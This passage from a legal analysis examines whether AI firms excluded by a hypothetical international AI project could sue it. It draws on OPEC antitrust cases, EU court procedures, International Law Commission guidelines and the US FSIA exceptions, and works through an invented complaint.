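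In *Spectrum Stores Inc v. Citgo Petroleum Corporation* (2011), one group of retailers barely mentioned the OPEC governments' role in the conspiracy, but the Fifth Circuit still concluded that the core of both complaints was an agreement among states to limit production. The retailers also alleged that the companies had restricted output at their refineries, some of which were in the United States. That might have been a separate conspiracy among businesses, but the complaint gave too few details about it.

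The court dismissed the case mainly under the political question doctrine, which leaves certain decisions to Congress and the President. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court listed six signs of a political question, any one of which can justify dismissal. They include a constitutional provision that gives the matter to another branch, a lack of workable legal standards, and a risk that the branches will contradict each other. The Fifth Circuit found that all six pointed towards dismissal.

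The court relied heavily on a brief it had requested from the US government. Four departments warned that the suit could immediately disrupt oil imports and damage cooperation on terrorism and nuclear weapons. They said the United States had dealt with oil-producing countries through diplomacy for more than 35 years. Eleven foreign governments also filed briefs against the retailers. As an alternative ground, the court held that the act of state doctrine barred the claims. It largely followed the Ninth Circuit's 1981 reasoning and did not discuss *Kirkpatrick*.

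The retailers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that deciding it would not require invalidating any foreign government's act and that the conspirators had worked through an American company. The Court declined in October 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *Spectrum Stores, Inc. v. Citgo Petroleum Corp*.

The ruling on political questions is open to doubt. Judges regularly apply the Sherman Act to price-fixing, so they have legal standards for deciding such cases. A year later, in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court took a narrower view of the doctrine. It held that courts could decide whether Congress had the power to let Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace in their passports, even though the subject was diplomatically sensitive. An excluded firm with a claim under a specific statute could cite that decision.

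### The NOPEC bills

Members of Congress have tried since 2000 to open American courts to suits against OPEC countries through bills called NOPEC (No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels). In 2007 one version passed the House 345 to 72 and another passed the Senate 70 to 23, but neither became law, and the Bush and Obama administrations both opposed the idea, according to Fortune's *Congress Is Again Pushing a Bill That Lets the U.S. Sue OPEC* (2018). Opponents worry about diplomatic harm, and Axios' *NOPEC bill risks volatile oil prices and blowback from U.S. allies* (2019) warned that enforcement could also unsettle the oil market.

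Congress Docket's *H.R. 3081 NOPEC* summarizes a House bill from May 2023 that would forbid foreign states to act together to limit oil production or set prices in ways that affect the American market. An earlier Senate version would also have ruled out sovereign immunity and the act of state doctrine as defences, according to the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of its sponsors. But only the Justice Department could have sued. The Fifth Circuit cited this limit as evidence that Congress and the President agreed on avoiding private lawsuits, but the evidence is weak because Congress never enacted the bill.

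Senators reintroduced their own version in March 2023, as EnergyNow's *U.S. senators reintroduce bill to pressure OPEC oil producer group* (2023) reported. Both 2023 bills lapsed without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2025, so the obstacles that stopped the union and the retailers remain as of December 2026.

A similar law on AI would not let an excluded firm sue on its own, so the firm would have to persuade the Attorney General to bring the case. Exxon was much better placed under the Helms-Burton Act, which let it sue for itself.

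### Comparing oil production with AI training

Suppose Japan, the Netherlands and several other countries created an AI body without the United States. They might ban private frontier training at home and reserve their chipmaking equipment for manufacturers that supplied the body. An American firm could still train models in the United States, but it might not get enough chips.

A suit against those governments would probably fail for the same reasons as the union's. Outlawing an activity is even more clearly a governmental power than selling oil is, and export controls resemble OPEC's limits because in both cases a state decides what may leave its territory. If motives matter, as the Ninth Circuit thought, preventing dangerous AI is at least as good a public purpose as raising revenue.

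The analogy is weaker for the AI body itself. OPEC coordinates its members' policies, but the members and their companies sell the oil. The AI body would train its own models and might sell them while its members kept competitors out. In *Spectrum Stores*, the Fifth Circuit noted that a state can lose immunity when it acts as a private player in a market rather than as the market's regulator. The AI body's members would regulate a market in which their joint project competed.

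The court refused to apply the distinction between commercial and governmental acts to the act of state doctrine, but the doctrine protects the official acts of foreign states, and an international organization is not a state. If the AI body demanded that chipmakers sell to nobody else, a firm could make two untested arguments. It could argue that the demand was an ordinary business decision, and that the body is a "person" under the Sherman Act even though its members are not. The Act covers associations that exist under foreign law, and the Eleventh Circuit classed OPEC as an association when it considered service of process.

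The act of state doctrine's territorial limit could also help the firm, since the doctrine covers only what a government can complete within its own borders. The Fifth Circuit found this limit easy to apply to oil, because a country decides how much to extract from its own ground. If the members pressed a cloud company in Texas to turn the firm away, that pressure would take effect in the United States, so the doctrine should not protect it.

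Much would depend on the US government's position. In 2011 it told the court that a ruling against OPEC's members would damage national security. A President who had stayed out of the AI body because it threatened American companies might tell a court that the suit would do no harm, which would remove much of the case for dismissal. But the United States might still need the members' cooperation, for instance because American chipmakers relied on Dutch machines, and the government would then have reason to oppose the firm's suit.

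## A project that outsiders can sue: the proposed EU joint undertaking

An international AI project could be set up as a joint undertaking, a type of body that the EU can create for research. The EU treaties give the Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, the power to annul a joint undertaking's decisions and make it pay damages, so the project would have no immunity in that court. By contrast, nobody who sued OPEC found a court that would judge it. A firm excluded from the project could still lose its case, but for different reasons from those that defeated most of the plaintiffs so far.

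### The blueprint for a "CERN for AI"

The most detailed plan for such a project is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It proposes a public institution that would do research on trustworthy general-purpose AI and turn promising results into advanced systems. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that the institution would need €30–35 billion in its first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. It would be more commercial than CERN, because it would license some of its models to trusted companies and rent out spare computing time. The plan would not ban private frontier development, so an excluded firm would lose access to a large public resource but could keep training models with its own money.

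The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and could use the models with the highest security level. Partial members would have access only to less sensitive work, such as products that run in the cloud. A firm from a full member country could still lose access because of its ties to an untrusted government, and a firm from outside could join particular programmes under strict security rules.

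A board of political representatives from the member countries would control the institution, with votes partly weighted by each country's investment. Companies would only advise. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that AI is becoming a geopolitical matter and that a politically neutral board would invite hidden influence. INTELSAT's members governed it in a similar way, and the proposed board carries the same risk that governments will use it to favour their own industries. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that risk and would keep the board out of day-to-day decisions.

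The think tank commissioned a legal analysis from The Good Lobby, a non-profit organization, which compared six existing models: CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, EuroHPC, the EU's research infrastructure consortia and the Belgian research centre Imec. The new institution had to meet seven requirements. It had to be able to:

- hire flexibly and pay competitive salaries;
- take money from the EU, countries and companies;
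- develop commercial products;
- share the benefits among its contributors;
- remain under public control;
- admit non-EU countries as full members;
- start work soon after the formal proposal.

The Good Lobby concluded that a joint undertaking was the best fit. The EU can create one under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Joint undertakings exist for public-private partnerships and can set their own employment conditions. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after its proposal, whereas a new treaty organization like CERN could take years. The Good Lobby rejected the European Research Council's structure partly because it cannot act as a legal entity.

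None of the seven requirements concerns claims by outsiders. If the EU followed the plan, people could sue the project, but mainly as a side effect of the EU wanting one that could start quickly.

### The gigafactories

The EU has not created this institution, but it has given EuroHPC a larger role in AI. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets EuroHPC support "AI gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train and run very large models. The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of a centre's computing infrastructure. The participating countries must at least match that, and the consortium that builds and operates the centre pays the rest.

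The EU opened bidding for up to seven centres on 30 July 2026. It hopes for more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion had been committed by then.

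The regulation already shows how an EU project might exclude a company. The entity that represents a consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under EU control. Companies from countries that do not participate in EuroHPC face restrictions or exclusion if their involvement would be "contrary to the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". In principle, these limits do not apply if the company's country has signed a cooperation agreement. A company that only wanted to rent computing time could also be refused, because a committee of public funders must approve any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might raise such concerns.

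The European Future AI Initiative, the new joint laboratory that governments have launched, is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, not a joint undertaking. EU law leaves disputes between such a consortium and outsiders largely to the national courts, according to the law of the country where the consortium has its seat. The procedures below would therefore apply to a gigafactory decision by EuroHPC, or to the think tank's proposed institution, but mostly not to the Initiative.

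### Asking the court to annul a decision

Article 263 TFEU allows people and companies, including foreign ones, to challenge an EU body's act if it changes an outsider's legal position. The case starts in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. The judges can annul the act if the body had no power to adopt it, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its powers. The plaintiff has only about two months to sue. If the plaintiff wins, the body must decide again, and may reach the same result with better reasons.

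A company whose bid is rejected can challenge the rejection. To challenge a decision about someone else, or a general rule, a company must normally show "direct and individual concern". Concern is direct if the act itself changes the company's legal position and leaves no real discretion to whoever carries it out.

Individual concern is usually the harder condition, because of *Plaumann v Commission* (1963). Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, challenged the European Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the import duty on them. The Court of Justice held that outsiders must show that an act affects them because of attributes peculiar to them, or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Anyone could start importing clementines, so Plaumann had no right to sue. The same reasoning would hurt an AI developer, because anyone may in principle try to train a frontier model,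 even though very few companies can afford to.

A firm's best answer would be that it has a right or an investment that nobody else has. In *Codorníu v Council* (1994), a Spanish winemaker had used the word "crémant" in a trademark since 1924, and an EU regulation later reserved the word for certain French and Luxembourg wines. The court found that the trademark set Codorníu apart from other producers, and annulled the provision. In *Nord Stream 2 v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court accepted that new gas rules individually concerned the company building a pipeline from Russia, because no other pipeline was in the same position. The company lost on the merits two years later. An AI firm could make a similar argument if the new project's rules alone made its half-built data centre useless.

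Since 2009 companies have needed to show only direct concern to challenge a "regulatory act" that requires no implementing measures. A regulatory act is a general rule that did not go through a legislative procedure. The Council creates joint undertakings under Article 188, which does not call for a legislative procedure, so a company might be able to challenge a founding regulation that itself excluded a class of companies without meeting the *Plaumann* test. But EuroHPC's regulation leaves the details of exclusion to calls for bids and a work programme, so a company would probably have to wait for one of those and challenge it.

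The firm can avoid both conditions by going to a national court if a national authority has enforced the rule against it. It can argue there that the EU rule is invalid, and the national judge can refer that question to the Court of Justice, which alone can strike the rule down. This route is of little use if the EU body acts by itself and there is no national decision to attack.

Even a firm with the right to sue might have a weak case. EU judges give considerable discretion to bodies that make technical or security assessments, and look mainly for clear errors, unfair procedure and missing reasons. A foreign firm may also have no right to equal treatment. In *Kolin* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a Turkish company could not rely on the EU's procurement directive in a dispute over a Croatian railway contract, because Turkey had no agreement with the EU guaranteeing equal access to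 such contracts. The United States belongs to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, but the agreement covers only listed public bodies and has an exception for national security.

### Nexans and the fusion project

Companies have brought such cases. Fusion for Energy, a joint undertaking in Barcelona, supplies the EU's share of the ITER fusion reactor. It was set up under the Euratom treaty rather than Article 187, but the same court reviews its decisions. In 2010 Fusion for Energy rejected a bid from the French cable maker Nexans and gave the contract to a competitor. Nexans asked the General Court to annul both decisions and award damages, alleging among other things a conflict of interest.

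The court dismissed the whole case in *Nexans France v Fusion for Energy* (2013), about two and a half years after Nexans sued. For the company, this was no better than losing on immunity. But the judges considered its complaints about the tender, which is more than the subcontractors on CERN's tunnel obtained in two arbitrations and several rounds of litigation. The case also took far less time than *Jam*, in which the courts eventually held that the villagers could not sue the IFC. But Nexans had bid for the contract, and a competitor that the rules kept from bidding would first have had to satisfy the *Plaumann* test for standing.

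### Claiming damages

A firm that cannot get a decision annulled may still be able to claim compensation for its losses. Article 268 gives the Court of Justice jurisdiction over these claims, and Article 340 makes the EU liable for harm that its institutions or staff cause in the course of their duties. The regulations that create joint undertakings usually repeat this rule and make the joint undertaking itself responsible for paying. The firm has five years to sue and does not need to show individual concern.

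A claimant must prove that the body broke a rule intended to protect people or companies like the claimant, that the breach was "sufficiently serious", and that it directly caused the claimant's loss. Many claims fail on the second condition. Where the body has discretion, it must have "manifestly and gravely" exceeded the limits of that discretion, so an ordinary mistake is not enough.

The court set out this test in *Bergaderm v Commission* (2000), a case that resembles what an AI firm might face if the project restricted it on safety grounds. Bergaderm made a sun oil containing psoralens, substances in bergamot oil that might cause cancer. The Commission limited psoralens so strictly that the company could no longer sell the product and went into liquidation. Bergaderm argued that the Commission had misread the science. The judges found no sufficiently serious breach, because the Commission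 had consulted a scientific committee and could act cautiously while the risk remained uncertain. An AI body that had taken expert advice before keeping a company from dangerous models would make the same defence.

A claim that the exclusion was lawful but unfairly costly would be less likely to succeed. The Court of Justice held in *FIAMM* (2008) that the EU does not have to compensate companies for harm from lawful legislation. In that case, an Italian battery maker paid extra American duties because of a trade dispute over bananas.

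### Contracts and seizure

Contract disputes follow separate rules. Article 272 lets the parties to an EU contract choose the Court of Justice through what the treaty rather misleadingly calls an "arbitration clause". The gigafactory regulation requires such a clause in every agreement between EuroHPC and the representative of a consortium. If a supplier's contract has no such clause, the supplier can sue in the ordinary national courts, because under Article 274 they do not lose jurisdiction merely because the EU is a party. These rules would not help an excluded firm, since it would have no contract to rely on, just as ESA's agreement to be sued in New Jersey would not help it.

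The EU still has some traditional privileges under a protocol to its treaties, and founding regulations extend them to joint undertakings. National authorities may not search EU premises, and the archives are inviolable. Nobody may seize EU property without permission from the Court of Justice, which asks whether the seizure would interfere with the EU's work or independence. A creditor would struggle to get permission to seize the processors of a working AI cluster. But creditors would need seizure less than the Tin Council's creditors did, because the EU has a budget and must comply with its own court's judgments.

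The inviolability of the archives is also less of an obstacle than at CERN, because joint undertakings come under the EU's law on public access to documents. A firm with an address in the EU can ask for minutes or evaluation reports without suing anyone. The joint undertaking can withhold documents to protect security or another company's commercial secrets, but the firm can challenge a refusal in the General Court.

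An American firm might prefer to sue in an American court. In *European Community v. RJR Nabisco* (2014), the Second Circuit treated the EU's predecessor as an agency of a foreign state under the FSIA. The Supreme Court later reversed the ruling on other grounds. If courts treated a joint undertaking the same way, it would have only restrictive immunity in the United States, and the firm would again have to show commercial activity connected to the United States.

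### What the International Law Commission recommends

The EU court works as a forum because every member state has accepted its authority. An AI body that included the United States or China would need another forum. The International Law Commission, a group of experts that the UN General Assembly elects to develop international law, has drafted twelve guidelines on this problem and adopted them on first reading on 29 May 2026 (*Daily Bulletin*, 2026). The guidelines are recommendations, and the Commission still has to adopt them on second reading, normally after governments have commented.

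In *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, Fife (2026), the chair of the drafting committee, explained the compromises behind the text. Guideline 9, addressed to states, provides that an organization's immunity "is to be respected", a compromise between members who wanted "shall" and others who wanted "should". Under Guideline 10, which was added for balance, organizations are to provide appropriate ways of settling disputes with private parties. It covers more than the contracts and private-law claims in the UN's 1946 convention. An excluded competitor would benefit from that breadth, since it might have neither a contract nor a recognized private-law claim.

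Guideline 11 adopts the "reasonable alternative means" test from *Waite and Kennedy*. It names arbitration and administrative tribunals as examples, and Fife said that the wording could also include an ombudsperson. The method must be effective and must not amount to a denial of justice. But the committee did not want to suggest that organizations have to waive immunity or submit to national courts. An AI body could follow every guideline and still prevent excluded firms from suing it in any ordinary court.

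Guideline 8 asks the parties to take account of any disparity between them, and the committee had in mind that either party could be the weaker one. That is sensible here, because a leading AI company might have more money and lawyers than the body it was suing.

### Arbitration, a tribunal or a complaints office

Compulsory arbitration would be the quickest forum to set up. The founding treaty could contain a permanent offer to arbitrate with any company harmed by the body's decisions, much as investment treaties let foreign investors take a government to arbitration without a contract. Such an offer would cover claims like those of CERN's subcontractors, which fell outside CERN's arbitration clause. It could also help a firm that wins an award enforce it in the United States. The FSIA's arbitration exception covers agreements made "for the benefit of a private party", and in *Chevron v.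 Ecuador* (2015) the D.C. Circuit applied it to an arbitration offer in an investment treaty.

Arbitration has drawbacks for a body that makes many related decisions. Different panels might disagree about the same exclusion rule, and their hearings are often private. The treaty would also have to state what the body owes to outsiders. Investment treaties do this by promising fair treatment or compensation for expropriation. Without such promises, an excluded firm could start arbitration but would have few legal grounds for its claim.

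A permanent tribunal could build up consistent case law, and the law of the sea offers a close precedent. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put mining of the international seabed under the International Seabed Authority and planned for the Authority to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners therefore faced a regulator that might also become their competitor, as AI firms would. The convention created a Seabed Disputes Chamber where a company can sue the Authority for refusing it a contract, if the company has a member state's sponsorship and has met the other conditions for applying.

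The chamber can decide whether the Authority broke the convention or misused its power in a particular case, and it can hear claims for damages. It may not replace the Authority's discretion with its own or strike down the Authority's rules. An AI treaty could copy most of this arrangement. The sponsorship rule would be a poor fit, however, because an American firm could not use the tribunal if the United States stayed out and no member would sponsor the firm.

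If the EU joined the AI body, the tribunal would have to leave the interpretation of EU law to the Court of Justice. That court has blocked several plans for international courts because they would have interfered with this role. In 2019 it approved the investment tribunal in the EU's trade agreement with Canada, partly because that tribunal could not give binding interpretations of EU law.

An internal complaints office would be cheaper and could deal with small grievances, such as an unexplained delay in a licence, but management can usually ignore it. The IFC's ombudsman agreed with much of what the villagers in *Jam* alleged, and they still received no compensation. The EU has both a court and an ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding. A complaints office would help an excluded firm mainly by providing evidence, provided that the treaty let the firm use the findings before a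 tribunal.

### Whether the body should have full immunity

The argument for full immunity from national courts is strongest when members distrust each other, because neither China nor the United States would want to fund a project that the other's judges could halt. If rival powers stayed out for that reason, a project meant to slow a dangerous race would lose the participants it most needed.

However, an AI body could have far more power over its competitors than CERN or ESA has over anyone. If its members had also outlawed private frontier training, a company wrongly shut out could not go elsewhere. Full immunity without another forum would leave the body to judge its own mistakes, and the members would have little reason to correct a mistake that benefited them. Companies that could not sue might instead lobby their governments to leave the project or revoke its privileges, which could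 damage it more than a lawsuit would.

The EU's experience suggests that a project can be independent of national courts and still be subject to judicial review. The EU courts in Luxembourg can annul a joint undertaking's decisions, although national courts cannot. Secrecy need not prevent such review, since the General Court's rules allow judges, in exceptional cases, to rely on security-sensitive material without disclosing it to the other side. This procedure disadvantages the plaintiff, but less than dismissing the case at the outset would.

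Combining immunity in national courts with a binding tribunal therefore seems better than full immunity or ordinary litigation. The members would still have to decide whether the tribunal could suspend the project's work or only award money. Rival governments would more readily accept a tribunal that could only award money, and a competitor could not use it to stop the project. But an excluded firm could not get the remedy it probably wanted most, and a rich enough project could pay the damages to keep the firm out.

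## One complaint by an excluded AI firm, claim by claim

The complaint in this section is invented. It concerns an AI body that the President has validly designated under the IOIA. The United States is a member, and the founding treaty gives the body the power to license large training runs. Under the members' laws, training above the limit without a licence is a crime. The body also trains its own models and sells access to them online, including to American companies. It refuses a licence to a firm in California, which sues it in an American federal court for $22.4 billion:

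- $0.4 billion for unpaid computing services. The body rented processors in the firm's data centre in Texas, agreed to pay into the firm's bank account in California, and then stopped paying.
- $2 billion for stolen trade secrets. The rental contract gave the body's engineers access to the firm's servers. The firm alleges that they copied its training methods, which the body used to improve a model it sells.
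- $20 billion for the profits the firm expected from models it may no longer train.

Judges decide immunity separately for each claim, as a U.S. district judge did with the Cuban doctors' claims in *Matos v. Pan American Health Organization* (2020). Even if the firm's contract claim can proceed, the other two must therefore each overcome immunity on their own.

### An AI body based in the United States

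Suppose first that the body's headquarters and data centres are in Virginia. The contract claim is then easy, because companies routinely rent processors from each other, the firm provided them in Texas, and it complains only that the body did not pay. Under the U.S. Code's *Jurisdictional Immunities of Foreign States* (2022), an activity's commercial character depends on its nature and not its purpose, so the rental would be commercial even if the body needed the processors to make AI safer. The claim is much like the software supplier's claim against the European Space Agency.

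The trade secrets claim is harder because governments steal information too. In *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020), an American political fundraiser accused Qatar of hacking his emails and passing them to journalists. The Ninth Circuit held that Qatar was immune because spying on a foreigner is a state activity, not a commercial one. But *BP Chemicals v. Jiangsu Sopo* (2002) is closer to the firm's case. BP accused a Chinese state company of using BP's secret process for making acetic acid, and the Eighth Circuit let the suit proceed, partly because the company had sent technical details to equipment suppliers in the United States.

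The body might argue that its engineers were checking whether the firm had broken the training limit. Inspecting the servers under a legal power could well be a sovereign act. But in this example the engineers got in as customers, and the body put what they copied into a product, as a dishonest competitor might, so the firm's claim would probably survive.

### Selling models and deciding who may train

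The firm lost its expected profits because the body refused it a licence, so that refusal is the gravamen (the conduct at the core) of its $20 billion claim. The firm would rather base the claim on the body's sales, which are plainly commercial, but those sales did not cause the loss. The court must therefore ask whether deciding who may train a large model is itself a commercial activity.

The firm could point out that the body has no police or criminal courts, and that only its members can make anything a crime. Without their laws, the body's decision would be an ordinary refusal of permission, as when a patent owner refuses to license an invention or a sports league turns away a new team. The firm could also quote *Weltover*, the case about Argentina's bonds, in which the Supreme Court contrasted a market's regulator with a private player in it. The body is a player, since it sells models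 and has just removed a competitor.

American antitrust law gives some reason to be suspicious of such arrangements. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practising dentists had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held that the board did not share the state's exemption from antitrust law, because its members had a stake in the market and the state did not actively supervise them. However, the Court did not decide whether the board's orders were commercial acts.

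The body would reply that a firm refused a patent licence can still invent something else, but training without a licence leads to prosecution. No private company can attach that penalty to a refusal. In *MOL v. Bangladesh* (1984), Bangladesh had cancelled an American company's licence to capture and export rhesus monkeys. The company argued that the licence was a business agreement that set prices and quantities, but the Ninth Circuit held that licensing the export of a natural resource was a sovereign act. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of the Inter-American Development Bank's power to bar suppliers.

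The body could also cite the OPEC litigation. Judge Hauk thought that an activity does not change its nature just because several countries agree on how to carry it out, and nobody would call this licensing system commercial if the United States ran it alone. Proving that the body had a bad motive for the refusal would not help the firm, since purpose does not count in deciding whether an activity is commercial.

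The body's argument is stronger, so the $20 billion claim would probably fail and $2.4 billion would remain. The answer might change if the treaty contained no ban and the body had kept the firm out by buying up all the newest chips, because buying chips is a commercial activity. The firm would then have to show that the purchases were illegal, which is a separate and difficult question. It could not simply add the chip purchases to the present complaint, because the ban would have cost it the same profits even if it had all the chips it wanted.

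### The tort exception

The firm might next try the FSIA's tort exception, which covers claims for money damages for personal injury, death, or "damage to or loss of property, occurring in the United States" caused by a wrongful act of a foreign state or its employees. It applies only to claims that the commercial activity exception does not cover.

The exception fits an international organization quite well, since an organization can injure someone without having territory or nationals. If one of the body's trucks hit a pedestrian in Virginia, or a fire at its data centre spread to the building next door, the victims could use the exception. *Jam* concerned only commercial activity, and the Supreme Court did not discuss the other exceptions. But if organizations have the same immunity as governments, the other exceptions should apply to them too.

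Two exclusions are obstacles to the $20 billion claim. The first covers discretionary functions, which are broadly decisions that involve policy judgment. Deciding which companies can safely train a powerful model is a clear example. The exclusion applies "regardless of whether the discretion be abused", so proving that the body acted from self-interest would not help the firm.

The other exclusion covers claims arising out of "interference with contract rights", along with libel, misrepresentation, deceit and a few others. The firm could argue that most of its $20 billion would have come from customers who had not yet signed contracts, so there was nothing to interfere with. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Art Metal-USA v. United States* (1985), a suit by a furniture maker that had stopped getting government orders. The court read the same words in the statute on tort claims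 against the US government to include lost future business.

If the commercial activity exception covers the firm's trade secrets, the firm is less likely to need the tort exception for them. If a judge decided that the copying was not commercial, the firm could argue that stealing files is not a policy decision and therefore not a discretionary function. But in *Broidy* the Ninth Circuit treated even the alleged hacking as a discretionary function. The firm would also have to persuade the judge that copying a secret is a "loss of property" when the owner still has the original.

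### The expropriation exception

Another exception allows some claims over property that a state has taken in violation of international law. The firm could argue that the ban had taken its data centre, or that the copying had taken its trade secrets. A plausible argument would not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Venezuela v. Helmerich & Payne* (2017), a case about an American company's oil rigs, that the exception applies only if the plaintiff actually shows a right in property and an unlawful taking.

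The data centre is a poor basis for claiming that property was taken, since the firm can still use it. Expected profits are not property that anyone has taken. Trade secrets are a better basis. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can count as property under the US Constitution.

In *Federal Republic of Germany v. Philipp* (2021), heirs of Jewish art dealers sued over medieval church treasures that the dealers had sold to the state of Prussia under Nazi pressure in 1935. The Supreme Court held that the exception does not cover a state's taking of its own nationals' property. Congress has since removed this obstacle for art that the Nazis took, in a law that President Trump signed in April 2026, according to Freshfields' *Supreme Court Declines Certiorari in the Jewish Religious Texts Case* (2026). The law does not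 help owners of other property.

Because an AI body has no nationals, the firm could argue that every owner is a foreigner to the body and that *Philipp* can therefore never protect it. The body would answer that the firm is American, the ban is an American law, and any taking is a domestic matter between the firm and the US government. The body seems right about the ban. It has no territory where it could pass an expropriation law, so any taking of the data centre would be done by a member state. The firm has a better argument about the trade secrets, because the body's own engineers copied them. But the firm would still have to show that the international rules on expropriation, which developed for states, bind an organization at all.

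The exception also requires a link between the property and commercial activity in the United States. In *Republic of Hungary v. Simon* (2025), Holocaust survivors alleged that Hungary had sold their families' belongings and mixed the money with its other funds, some of which it later spent in the United States. The Supreme Court unanimously held that mixing the money was not enough to show this link. For the same reason, the firm could not rely on the body's general revenue. It would have to trace its methods to something in the United States, such as a particular model running in Virginia.

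A dispute over a Jewish library narrowed the exception further. Chabad, a religious movement based in Brooklyn, sued Russia in 2004 for the return of books and manuscripts that Soviet authorities had seized. Russia left the case in 2009, and Chabad won by default. The court then fined Russia $50,000 a day for keeping the collection. Chabad tried to collect the fines from Tenex-USA, a Maryland company it considered an arm of the Russian state.

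Tenex-USA argued that the original judgment was void, and in 2024 the D.C. Circuit agreed. The judges held that a plaintiff can sue a foreign state itself under the exception only if the property is in the United States, and the library was in Moscow. The exception also covers property abroad if a state agency holds it and does business in the United States, but then only the agency loses its immunity. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 January 2026, against the US government's recommendation. The sanctions judgments had reached nearly $200 million, according to White & Case, the law firm that represented Tenex-USA.

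According to Freshfields, the Second and Fourth Circuits side with the D.C. Circuit, while the Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh allow suits against the state under either link. A California firm would therefore do better to sue at home, in the Ninth Circuit, than in Washington. But the exception is unlikely to add to the $2.4 billion, and could at most be a second route for the trade secrets claim.

### The same complaint against an AI body in Geneva

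Suppose the headquarters and data centres were in Geneva instead, and the body's engineers logged in to the Texas servers and its officials decided on licences from there. If the body had an agreement with Switzerland like CERN's, a Swiss court would dismiss all three claims, so the firm would again sue in the United States.

The $0.4 billion claim should survive the move. The body rented processors in Texas, which is substantial contact with the United States. Even if a judge decided that the failure to pay happened in Geneva, the firm could argue that it had a direct effect in the United States because the money was due in California. Argentina lost its immunity in *Weltover* on that ground, after it failed to make bond payments that were due in New York. The firm's argument would be weaker if the contract required payment in Geneva.

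An arbitration clause would be even safer. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *Devas Multimedia Private Ltd. v. Antrix Corp. Ltd* that the FSIA's arbitration exception does not require the dispute to have a commercial link to the United States. The case began when Antrix, an Indian state company, cancelled a satellite deal with Devas, a private Indian company. If arbitrators in Geneva ordered the AI body to pay, the firm could ask an American court to confirm the award, because Switzerland and the United States have both joined the 1958 treaty on enforcing arbitration awards. The clause would not help with the exclusion claim.

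It is uncertain whether the firm could recover the $2 billion. Under the *Jam* rulings, a judge would look for the conduct that injured the firm, which is arguably the copying and the training in Geneva. The firm would stress that the files were in Texas and that the body sells the improved model to Americans. Its loss of those customers might be a direct effect in the United States, though courts generally want more than an American company's financial loss. If immunity did not bar the claim, the firm might also recover for sales in other countries. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the Seventh Circuit allowed damages for worldwide sales under the federal trade secrets law because the defendant had marketed its products in the United States.

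The tort exception probably wouldn't cover the copying. The Federal Judicial Center's *FSIA Guide* (2018), a handbook for judges, treats the exception as limited to torts in the United States. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American in Maryland accused the Ethiopian government of infecting his computer with spyware. The D.C. Circuit held that Ethiopia was immune because the entire tort has to occur in the United States, and people abroad had planned and directed the spying. The firm would have the same problem suing over copying by engineers who never left Geneva.

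The $20 billion claim fails more clearly than before. Refusing a licence is no more commercial in Geneva than in Virginia, and the body now does it outside the United States. The firm feels the effect in the United States, but the body's decision causes the loss only through an American law and American prosecutors, so the effect may not be direct.

### Personal jurisdiction

Even if the body has no immunity, the court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over this particular defendant. The firm could easily establish this if the body had its headquarters in Virginia, since defendants can normally be sued where they are based. If the body were in Geneva, the firm would have to rely on the body's dealings with the United States. Courts traditionally ask whether a defendant has "minimum contacts" with the place where it is being sued, meaning enough contact to make the suit fair.

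Two Supreme Court decisions of June 2025 relaxed this requirement. The earlier one, *CC/Devas v. Antrix*, came in the satellite dispute. Arbitrators had awarded Devas $562.5 million, and it asked a court in Seattle to confirm the award. The Ninth Circuit refused because Antrix had too little connection with the United States, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Alito wrote that personal jurisdiction exists under the FSIA "when an immunity exception applies and service is proper", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Additional "Minimum Contacts" Requirement For Personal Jurisdiction* (2025).

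The other decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), concerned the constitutional limits. American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank had sued the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority. A 2019 law named both and treated them as accepting jurisdiction if they carried on certain activities in the United States or made certain payments to people who had attacked Americans. The Court upheld the law. It reasoned that the minimum contacts test partly serves to keep the American states from intruding on each other, a concern that does not arise when the federal government exercises its own power. Following this decision, the Second Circuit reinstated a $655.5 million judgment in March 2026, according to the victims' lawyers, Arnold & Porter (2026).

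The Supreme Court left open whether jurisdiction must still be reasonable. When Antrix's case returned, the Ninth Circuit assumed that it must. It weighed the United States' interest in the case, the burden on the defendant and the plaintiff's interest in a remedy, and found jurisdiction over Antrix reasonable. Freshfields' *Devas v. Antrix* (2026) points out that the judges did not consider Antrix's contacts with the United States. An AI body with billions of dollars and a large legal department would have little basis for complaining about the burden.

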